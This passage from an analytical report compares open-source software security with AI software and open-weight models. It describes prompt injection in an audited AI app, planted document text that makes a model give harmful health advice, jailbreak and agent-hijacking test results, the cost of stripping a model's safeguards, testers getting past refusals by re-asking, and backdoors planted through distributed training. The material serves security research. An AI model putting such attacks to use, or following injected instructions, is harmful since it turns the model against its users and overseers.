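If the GitHub account and the npm login each have a 1 percent yearly chance of being compromised, and the two are independent, the chance that an attacker gets both is 0.01 percent. If half of the attackers who get into GitHub also find the npm login on the same infected computer, the chance is 0.5 percent, so the second approval only halves the risk. The keyv attackers gave no sign of having the npm login, so staging would probably have stopped them. It would not have stopped the xz attacker, who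 was a maintainer and could have approved the backdoored release.

GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes how projects that still need tokens can use staging. A stage-only token lets its holder upload a release for approval but not publish it. The holder can still change which existing version users get by default, so a thief could send users back to an old version with a known vulnerability.

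### Delays before installation

The simplest rule in the table is to wait before installing a new release. People usually find malicious releases quickly, so a tool that ignores releases less than a day or a week old will usually avoid installing them.

Santos-Grueiro's figures make this the best-supported rule. Half of the 41 malicious releases were online for 3.1 hours or less, and the longest known time online was 2.5 days.

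| Rule applied to the 41 malicious releases | Kept out |
|---|---|
| Refuse releases with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones | 17 |
| Wait one day | 36 |
| Wait seven days | 40 |

The removal time is unknown for the one release that lasted beyond the week. PyPI's records suggest a similar timescale. In 2025 it dealt with 66 percent of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day, and the slowest took four days. These times are measured from the report, but a user's delay before installing a release also has to cover the time before anyone reports the malware.

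Waiting to install new releases might work less well if everybody did it, because no users would be running a malicious release early enough to notice a problem. This is a bigger concern for attacks like the xz backdoor, which a user discovered by chance, than for attacks on npm, where the security companies that caught ChainDrop scan new releases automatically. Attackers could also adapt to the wait. Most of those behind the 41 releases had no reason to stay hidden for a week, and a worm that lay dormant for eight days might get past a week's wait much more often.

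Waiting also delays repairs. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits three days by default but proposes known security fixes immediately. This exception helps only with releases labeled as security fixes, and many fixes never receive a CVE. In Santos-Grueiro's data, a three-day wait would have kept out as many malicious releases as a seven-day wait.

The default matters because few projects chose a delay when they had to turn it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. In the first ten months, 135 (9 percent) turned the delay on. Of the 75 decisions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker. Most chose seven days and left the finer settings alone. The study did not measure how many attacks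 the delay stopped.

Companies can now make all their programmers wait before installing new package releases. In October, GitHub (2026) began a public trial of a package firewall that sits between a company's machines and the registries. The firewall can hold back new releases and check for malware warnings and missing attestations.

An attacker might try to get around any age limit by adding a malicious file to an old release. Trent (2026) notes in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that PyPI now freezes older releases to prevent this.

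### Scorecard and vulnerability counts

If good practices prevent flaws, projects that follow more of them should have fewer vulnerabilities. Researchers can test this with the Scorecard tool, which scores each practice from 0 to 10 and takes a weighted average. The weights are 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5 for critical, high, medium and low risk, according to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022). A project with full marks for code review (weight 7.5), a published security policy (5) and a license (2.5), but zero for protecting its main code from unreviewed changes (7.5), would score 150 ÷ 22.5, or 6.7, on these four practices. Code review counts three times as much as a license file, which does nothing for security.

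Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared the Scorecard scores of 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with the number of vulnerabilities reported in them. Unexpectedly, each additional point was associated with half a vulnerability more.

Good practices probably don't cause the extra flaws. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and Zahan and colleagues suggest that the most popular ones attract both better practices and more people looking for flaws. People can also find out where to report flaws if a project has a security policy. Timing is another problem, because the scores describe projects in 2022, while the vulnerabilities had accumulated over years. A project that tightened its rules after a bad year would have a high score and a long list of old flaws.

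The study also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it cannot show whether well-run packages are more likely to have none, which is arguably what users most want to know.

Zahan and colleagues identified four practices as the most important: active maintenance, code review, protection of the main code and a security policy. A practice counted as important if it helped a statistical model predict the number of vulnerabilities, whether it was associated with more of them or fewer. Even the best model explained only 12 percent of the variation between packages, and one did slightly worse than guessing the average every time. The paper advises that these practices will improve security, but its data don't show this.

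*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), a later study by researchers at the same university, found the opposite. Among about 145,000 npm packages, those with higher scores tended to have fewer open vulnerabilities and to update their dependencies faster. The earlier study counted every flaw ever reported, which penalizes projects that people examine closely. The later one counted only flaws that were still open, a measure that rewards upkeep and is closer to a user's actual risk. Neither study randomized who adopted the practices, and a project with time to follow the rules probably also has time to install updates.

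### Owners, companies and foundations

Whether a project can enforce these rules depends on who runs it. Open-source projects are commonly run in one of three ways, and foundations differ considerably from one another.

| Arrangement | Who approves a release | If the leader leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sole owner, such as xz before 2022 | The owner | The owner must hand over access, or others start a copy |
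| Company-led, such as Chromium | Company staff | The company appoints somebody or drops the project |
| Apache Software Foundation | A committee vote with at least three in favor | The rest of the committee carries on |
| Linux kernel, which the Linux Foundation supports | Torvalds, for the main version | Other senior developers can step in, as Kroah-Hartman did for a release in 2018 |
| Python, which the Python Software Foundation supports | A release manager | An elected council of five leads the project |

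Python's developers elected their first council in 2019, after the language's creator, Guido van Rossum, gave up the final say in 2018. No more than two of the council's five members may work for the same employer. Apache's three-vote rule is a form of compulsory second review, since each voter is supposed to check the release first. It did not stop Log4Shell, because the reviewers saw nothing wrong with the feature behind it. A thief who takes over a developer's account can also skip the vote if that account can upload a release without it.

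*On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) offers some indirect evidence about access rules. Of the 1,932 popular GitHub projects in the study, 315 (16 percent) had lost all the developers they most depended on. New core developers rescued 128 of those, or 41 percent. The rescuers' main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. A foundation can remove the second obstacle by granting access when an owner disappears. But Jia Tan gained control of xz by pressing for that kind of access, so a foundation that appoints successors quickly also needs a way to check who they are.

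Linux fixed the flaws Project Zero reported faster than Google did, but their products and staffs differ, so the response times do not show which arrangement is best. Nobody appears to have measured yet whether foundation projects suffer fewer breaches or repair flaws faster than similar projects under one person or one company. Foundations tend to accept projects that are already healthy, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of joining one. A good test would follow projects from before they joined a foundation until several years after, alongside similar projects that stayed out.

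### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU and assigns duties according to who makes money from the code.

The Act places most duties on manufacturers. They must design products securely, list the components, and provide security fixes, normally for at least five years. They must also check the open-source components they use. If a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it develops. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act thus addresses the free riding behind Heartbleed without imposing duties on volunteers who publish code outside a commercial activity.

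Under the Act, organizations that support open-source projects for commercial use, as foundations often do, are a separate category called open-source stewards. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report certain exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents, but they cannot be fined.

Only a small part of this applies by December 2026:

| Date | What begins to apply |
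|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design, checks on components and the article on stewards |

A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability in its product now has 24 hours to send a first warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notice, and 14 days after a fix becomes available to send a final report. Three months of reporting is far too short to show any effect on security. Once the remaining rules take effect, the most revealing measure may be whether manufacturers send maintainers finished patches or only more reports.

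### Central rules and open contribution

Compulsory login, staged publishing and the freeze on old releases centralize only the release process. npm decides how publishers prove their identity and when a release becomes available, but not who may write a package, what it should do or who may propose changes. Similarly, under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities supervise what companies sell, but anyone can still publish code.

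Second reviewers and delays, by contrast, decentralize control. A compulsory reviewer divides authority between two people instead of leaving it with a single account. A delay lets each user decide when a release is old enough to trust, which gives npm's users some of the protection that Linux distributions gave their users against the xz backdoor.

A less obvious drawback of trusted publishing and attestations is that they can depend on a single company. For keyv, GitHub hosted the code, ran the build, vouched for the build's identity and, through npm, delivered the package. A break-in at GitHub could defeat all of those checks together. PyPI and npm also accept some other build services, which spreads the risk a little. SLSA describes a stronger protection, in which independent organizations rebuild a package from its public source and compare the results. A clean rebuild would have exposed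 TanStack's corrupted releases but not keyv's malware, which was in the source and would have appeared in the rebuild too.

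## Evidence from AI models and AI software

Outsiders can rebuild a program and compare the result only if they have its source code. They have it for most of the software around AI models. They usually can't rebuild an open-weight model, because its developer keeps the training data and much of the training code private. The open-source record therefore applies much more directly to AI software than to the models themselves.

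### AI software

vLLM and Ollama are programs that run models, and PyTorch is a toolkit for training them. All three are ordinary code, with maintainers, dependencies and CVEs, and the same accidents and attacks can happen to them as to OpenSSL or keyv. Closed models share this exposure, since developers train both open and closed models with PyTorch, as the Linux Foundation points out.

In late 2024 Alpha-Omega and OSTIF had the security firm Ada Logics examine 25 popular open-source AI projects, including Ollama, LangChain and AutoGPT. Korczynski and Korczynski did the work without coordinating with the maintainers beforehand, so the results reflect the projects' normal practices.

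| What the reviewers looked for | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Active maintenance | 21 |
| A security policy | 9 |
| Static analysis | 6, of which one ran it on every change |
| Automatic updates of dependencies | 11 |
| Fuzz tests | 2, neither running continuously |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| Two independent approvals for every change | 0 |
| Any check of signatures, checksums or provenance on downloaded data | 0 |

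Only 24 percent of these projects used static analysis, while 59 percent of unpaid maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey said they did. Part of the difference is probably that Tidelift relied on maintainers' answers, while Ada Logics checked the projects itself. Eight of the 25 projects belong to Hugging Face, so the sample is also less varied than it looks. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code that users would rarely deploy.

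The review illustrates the gap between flaws found and flaws present. Thirteen projects had published CVEs in the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski found no sign that anyone had done security work on the other 12, so their lack of recent CVEs meant very little. They then spent four hours reading each project's code, 100 hours in all, and found ten vulnerabilities of kinds specific to AI. They also set up continuous fuzzing for one project, which has since exposed nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. By Anderson's formula, such quick results are typical of programs that have had little testing. GitHub stars don't measure how much review a project has had, and several of these projects had gained tens of thousands of stars within months.

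Some of the AI-specific flaws were familiar kinds of software mistakes. One application inserted a stranger's message into a longer text that used special markers to separate ordinary messages from privileged instructions to the model. It did not remove those markers from the stranger's text, so a stranger could write a message that the model would treat as a privileged instruction. This flaw is similar to SQL injection, and a reviewer can find it by reading the code.

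Another flaw affected an application that let people upload documents and ask a model about them. The reviewers planted text in one document that made the model give harmful health advice and leave out other documents. They could not point to a faulty line of code, because the program was working as its developers intended and the weakness was in how the model responds to text. They knew of no method that reliably prevents this kind of manipulation.

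The review is almost two years old, and some of the projects have probably improved. Alpha-Omega has since paid for a separate audit of vLLM.

### Malicious files on model hubs

A model file can run malicious code on the computer that loads it. Developers long saved models in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, and Python runs those instructions when someone loads the file. An attacker can upload a working model to Hugging Face with a password-stealing program inside. The danger is the same as with an infected npm package and doesn't depend on how the model answers questions. Safetensors, one of the 25 projects in the review, prevents this attack by storing only data.

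Estimates of how common such files are depend on what the scanner counts. By April 2025 Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined 1.41 million repositories and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious, or about 3.7 percent. Scanners often flag a file only because it uses a risky feature, perhaps for an innocent reason. JFrog, another security company, had reported about 100 models with malicious code in early 2024. The share of truly malicious models was therefore probably far below 3.7 percent. Neither figure includes attacks that the scanners missed or measures how many people loaded the files.

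OpenSSF is developing signatures for models and datasets, which would help users confirm who published a model. A signed model could still be malicious. For example, keyv's attestation correctly recorded the origin of a malicious package.

### Reading weights

A reader who knew what to look for could see that OpenSSL's Heartbeat code never compared two lengths, but a model's weights can't be read this way. A weight is typically a number, such as 0.0137, that the model multiplies by another number during a calculation. One behavior may depend on millions of weights, and each weight may contribute to many behaviors. Researchers can sometimes trace a behavior to patterns inside a model, but nobody can list what a model will do wrong by reading its weights.

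People have to find most flaws in a model by testing it. Suppose a model writes insecure code in response to one prompt in a million. Testers who try 100,000 random prompts have about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it even once. Someone who planted the flaw would know which prompt triggers it.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, make the most detailed case against applying the open-source analogy to AI models. They argue that the important innovation in open-source software was social and relied on two practices. Outsiders propose changes that the original project can merge, as Intel and AMD do when they add support for their chips to Linux, or they fork the project by taking the source and developing it in a new direction. Both practices require understanding what a change will do, and Nobel and colleagues think that outsiders cannot understand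 a model well enough without its training data.

Their example is a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from Nigerian English in the training data, but someone with only the weights can do little more than guess. They compare the problem to working out a cake's ingredients and recipe from the finished cake. Outsiders can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on new examples, but they may have to ask the original developer to fix deeper flaws, much as customers of a closed product would.

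This argument is right about merging but somewhat too pessimistic about what outsiders can build. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere could correct flaws in its own version without Moonshot's permission. But unlike fixes to Linux, its corrections do not automatically return to a shared version, so the next company to use the same base model may have to find and correct the same flaws.

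Sarah Myers West, in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, takes a more favorable view of openness. She also grants that people cannot verify a model as they can a conventional program, because its behavior is probabilistic and hard to predict, but she considers open models much better than "closed black boxes". Her reason is that large technology companies invest in security where it helps to sell products and neglect it elsewhere. She notes that they gave OpenSSL money during the crisis after Heartbleed, but the funding did not last.

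Randomness is probably the smaller part of the difficulty West describes. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can turn off most of the randomness but still cannot try every input. West's economic argument fits the history of OpenSSL and Microsoft's neglected key. It gives a reason to distrust closed developers, but it does not show that anybody will test the open models.

### What outsiders can do with a copy

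Defenders of open weights reply that people don't need to read a model to make it safer. According to the Linux Foundation, a broad community can examine an open model's behavior, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research needs access to the weights. An organization can also run the model without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the version the organization has tested.

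US government testing supports part of this reply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), downloaded the Chinese models it evaluated and ran them on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of closed American models, it used versions that are unavailable to the public and have some safeguards switched off.

Independent researchers testing some Chinese models also found that they wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to the congressional report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It is hard to imagine anyone finding this flaw by reading the models' weights. Without the training data, it is difficult to tell whether the flaw was intentional or a side effect of political censorship.

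These examples show that outsiders can test open models, but not how often they do. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, and most have probably had no security testing. As with OpenSSL, flaws in these models very likely go unnoticed because few people look for them, even though anyone could.

### Repair and recall

A short length check fixed Heartbleed without changing the rest of OpenSSL, but fixing a flaw inside a model usually means retraining it, at least briefly. Retraining changes numbers that the model also uses for other purposes, so the developer has to test the whole model for new faults. Anyone who fine-tuned the old version then has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one.

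Operators can respond more quickly by changing the software around the model. The Linux Foundation stresses that an AI agent, a system that uses a model to carry out tasks, also includes the code that connects the model to its tools and the rules that restrict what it may do. An operator can block suspicious inputs or require a person to approve each payment. Such changes work much like ordinary patches, and a project can distribute them the same way.

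Even advocates of open weights accept that the developer cannot recall copies of a released model. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, just as npm can withdraw a package, but people who already have the weights keep them.

This weakens Anderson's equivalence result, which assumes that developers remove each bug that testers find. If people keep using an old set of weights, its flaws remain however much others test it, and anybody can read about the ones already found. Testing then helps only the people who use later versions.

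Log4Shell showed that open-source software has the same problem with old copies, but nearly everyone who ran Log4j wanted a safe version. Someone who uses an open-weight model to write attack software wants a version without safeguards and can make one. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing a model's safeguards at under $200. Testers spent about $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a newer and much more capable model, from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. A criminal group could easily afford even the higher amount.

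Linux has no comparable safeguards, because nobody expects an operating system to refuse to run an attacker's program. Thirty years of experience with open-source software therefore provides much evidence about how to protect the people who run a program, but almost none about how to prevent them from misusing it.

### Security tests of open and closed models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 measure protection against both agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it works against its user. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model answers it when it would normally refuse.

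In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results of CAISI's comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026 (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of that model's successor.

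| Test | Open-weight Chinese model | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking, 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528: 12 times as likely to follow the attacker | Frontier models |
| Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528: answered 94% | Answered 8% |
| Best of 31 public hijacking attacks, 2026 | GLM-5.2: none succeeded | No advantage possible |
| Hijacking attacks adapted to each model, 2026 | GLM-5.2: resisted for longer than other open-weight models | Closed models resisted for longer still |
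| Ten exploit-building tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2: never refused | Not comparable as a single figure |
| Simple ways around safeguards, 2026 | GLM-5.3: worked 64% to 100% of the time | Claude models with safeguards: none worked |

The first two rows are weaker evidence against open weights than they appear, because the American models in the 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The 8 percent figure therefore covers both open and closed models. NIST's announcement gives no separate score for gpt-oss, so the comparison is between DeepSeek and American developers.

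GLM-5.2 is better evidence that openness alone does not make agents easy to hijack. It is as open as DeepSeek's models and also Chinese, yet no public attack hijacked it in tests that hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. Z.ai may have trained the model against such attacks, or a stronger model may be better at recognizing them. The 2025 and 2026 tests also differed, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

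The closed models' remaining lead has several possible causes. CAISI tested them with their developers' filters in place, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, because a company that downloads it gets none. The comparison fairly reflects what users receive, but it is a poor test of openness because a careful operator could add a filter against hijacking to GLM-5.2. CAISI also did not test Z.ai's own online service, which might have performed differently.

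Money and model strength matter too. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, a small fraction of what its largest American rivals earned. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that a later DeepSeek model was still well behind in general ability. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 is a more useful comparison for GLM-5.2, since CAISI and AISI both rated the two as similar on cyber tasks. Opus 4.6 was among the closed models in CAISI's security and safeguard tests, which suggests that model strength does not fully explain the gap.

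The testers also had their own interests. In NIST's announcement, the US commerce secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. AISI, a British government body, provides some independent support on safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

A cleaner experiment would compare gpt-oss with a closed OpenAI model of similar strength, so that the developer and budget were the same. Testers could run both models with the same filters and then without them. Any remaining difference would be better evidence about openness. The difference might be small for hijacking. For misuse, the open model's results with its safeguards on would matter little, because an attacker with the weights can remove them.

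### How long closed developers stay ahead

Keeping a capable model closed gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measured that time by comparing the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months.

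The gap closed again with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found in September that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. They acknowledged that defenders can use the same abilities. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

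Moonshot AI left a similar interval for Kimi K3, opening access to the model on 16 July and planning to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. Like npm's staged publishing, such a delay lets someone stop a release before the public can download it. Eleven days is long enough for a preliminary test, but hardly long enough for companies to fix the flaws that a new model could exploit.

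### The House report on Chinese models

The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the political case against Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. Their committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models since April, and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere in detail (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

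The chairs reached five main findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- The models spread because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the abilities of American models.
- Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology.
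- The security risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

They compare the situation to Huawei's, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress paid $5 billion to replace it. They expect models to be harder to remove, since anyone can copy, modify and rename them.

Their case studies support the worry about tracking models more than the one about removing them. Anysphere's use of Moonshot's model in Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer recognized it. But DoorDash, which had deployed 25 Chinese model families, told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately, and that one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Six months is a long time to leave a known flaw in place, but it is far less than the years it took to remove Huawei's equipment.

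The comparison with Huawei also mixes up different risks. Airbnb runs its modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, so Alibaba cannot switch them off or update them remotely. But any hidden behavior in the weights would be copied along with them. It might also spread to many products, because a few base models dominate. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads on the leading site, according to the committees. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, identifies Qwen as the largest model family on Hugging Face. Reliance on a few base models is the monoculture problem that Geer and colleagues saw in Windows, even though thousands of separate owners hold the copies.

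The committees also cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder, according to public reports, used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open weights, but not whether keeping DeepSeek's model closed would have protected the banks, since the attacker might have used something else.

The proposed remedies mostly concern who develops the models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a standard for recording where models come from, and an American open-weight initiative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* adds that the chairs want the government to let American open-weight developers use its computers. The chairs evidently regard open weights as acceptable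 and even desirable if an American company trains them.

The main counterarguments predate the report. In July the Linux Foundation urged policymakers to address specific harms and avoid sweeping restrictions. It also warned against treating distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, as theft in every case. In September, Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) attacked a related American bill as a product of anxiety about China's progress. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an obvious interest here. Neither argument resolves the concern about hidden behavior, which would require better tests of all models, including American ones.

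Distillation also complicates the case for closed models. If the committees are right that Chinese developers copied abilities from American models by querying them through thousands of accounts, then others can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights are secret.

### Training spread over many computers

A few projects have tried to decentralize the training of open-weight models as well as their use. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one place constantly exchange updates, which is impractical over the internet. In these projects, each participant trains a copy of the model for many steps and then sends the others only the total change. The participants average these changes, update their copies and repeat the process.

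Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that it completed in November 2024 with computers from 30 contributors on three continents. In 2025 it let strangers contribute computing power to INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, for the part of training in which the model practices on problems and later learns from its better answers. Anyone could join the main stage of training for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model from 2026. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and their organizers still chose the design and the training data, so the projects decentralized computing far more than decision-making.

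Open participation creates a weakest-link problem when changes are combined by a plain average, because any one participant can move the average by any amount. Suppose ten participants each send a change to one model weight. Nine honest participants send +1, and the tenth sends −109. The average is (9 − 109) ÷ 10 = −10, so one participant has reversed the direction of the change and made it ten times larger. Using the median (the middle value) would defeat this attack, because the median is still +1.

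Projects check contributions in two main ways:

- For practice answers, as in INTELLECT-2, a contributor sends a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with each answer. A checker runs the same text through the model and compares the fingerprints, which exposes anyone who used a cheaper model or made up the answer.
- For changes to the weights, as in Covenant-72B, a checker applies a participant's change to a copy of the model and measures whether the copy predicts sample text better than before.

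Both checks work well against laziness and crude sabotage, but a patient attacker is harder to stop. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that attackers who control a fifth of the participants can keep their changes within the normal variation among honest participants' changes. Using this method, they planted backdoors in small image-recognition models without reducing the models' accuracy, and several defenses designed to stop such attacks failed.

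A check that rewards better predictions has the same weakness. It would accept a change that improves the model overall but also adds a hidden response to a secret phrase. Jia Tan's mostly useful work on xz similarly helped get malicious changes accepted, but investigators could eventually separate those changes from the harmless ones. Nobody could do that with model weights after thousands of rounds of averaging, although a project that kept every contribution could retrain from an earlier point.

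The experiments on small image models do not show how easily the same attack would work on a large language model. No large project seems to have published a test in which hired attackers joined a training run and tried to plant a backdoor. Such a test would be more informative than another demonstration that distributed training can produce a working model.

### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from open-source software | AI software | Open-weight models |
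|---|---|---|
| Popularity does not guarantee review | Transfers: 12 of 25 popular projects showed no sign of security work | Transfers: outsiders can test models, but most have probably had little testing |
| Protecting publishing accounts prevents supply-chain attacks | Transfers | Transfers to the files on model hubs |
| A signed record of origin helps investigators | Transfers | In part: it identifies the publisher, but the training data usually stay private |
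| Outsiders find flaws that the owner missed | Transfers | In part: they find them by testing, and cannot find them by reading |
| Users can make repairs without the vendor | Transfers | In part: they can fine-tune or add filters, but cannot rebuild the model |
| Shared components spread flaws across separate owners | Transfers | Probably transfers: many products use the same few base models |
| Outsiders' fixes improve one shared version | Transfers | Mostly fails: each company corrects its own copy |
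| People who receive a fix want to install it | Transfers | Fails for misuse: attackers keep or create versions without safeguards |
| Paying for maintenance gets known flaws fixed | Transfers | In part: only the original developer can retrain the model from the start |
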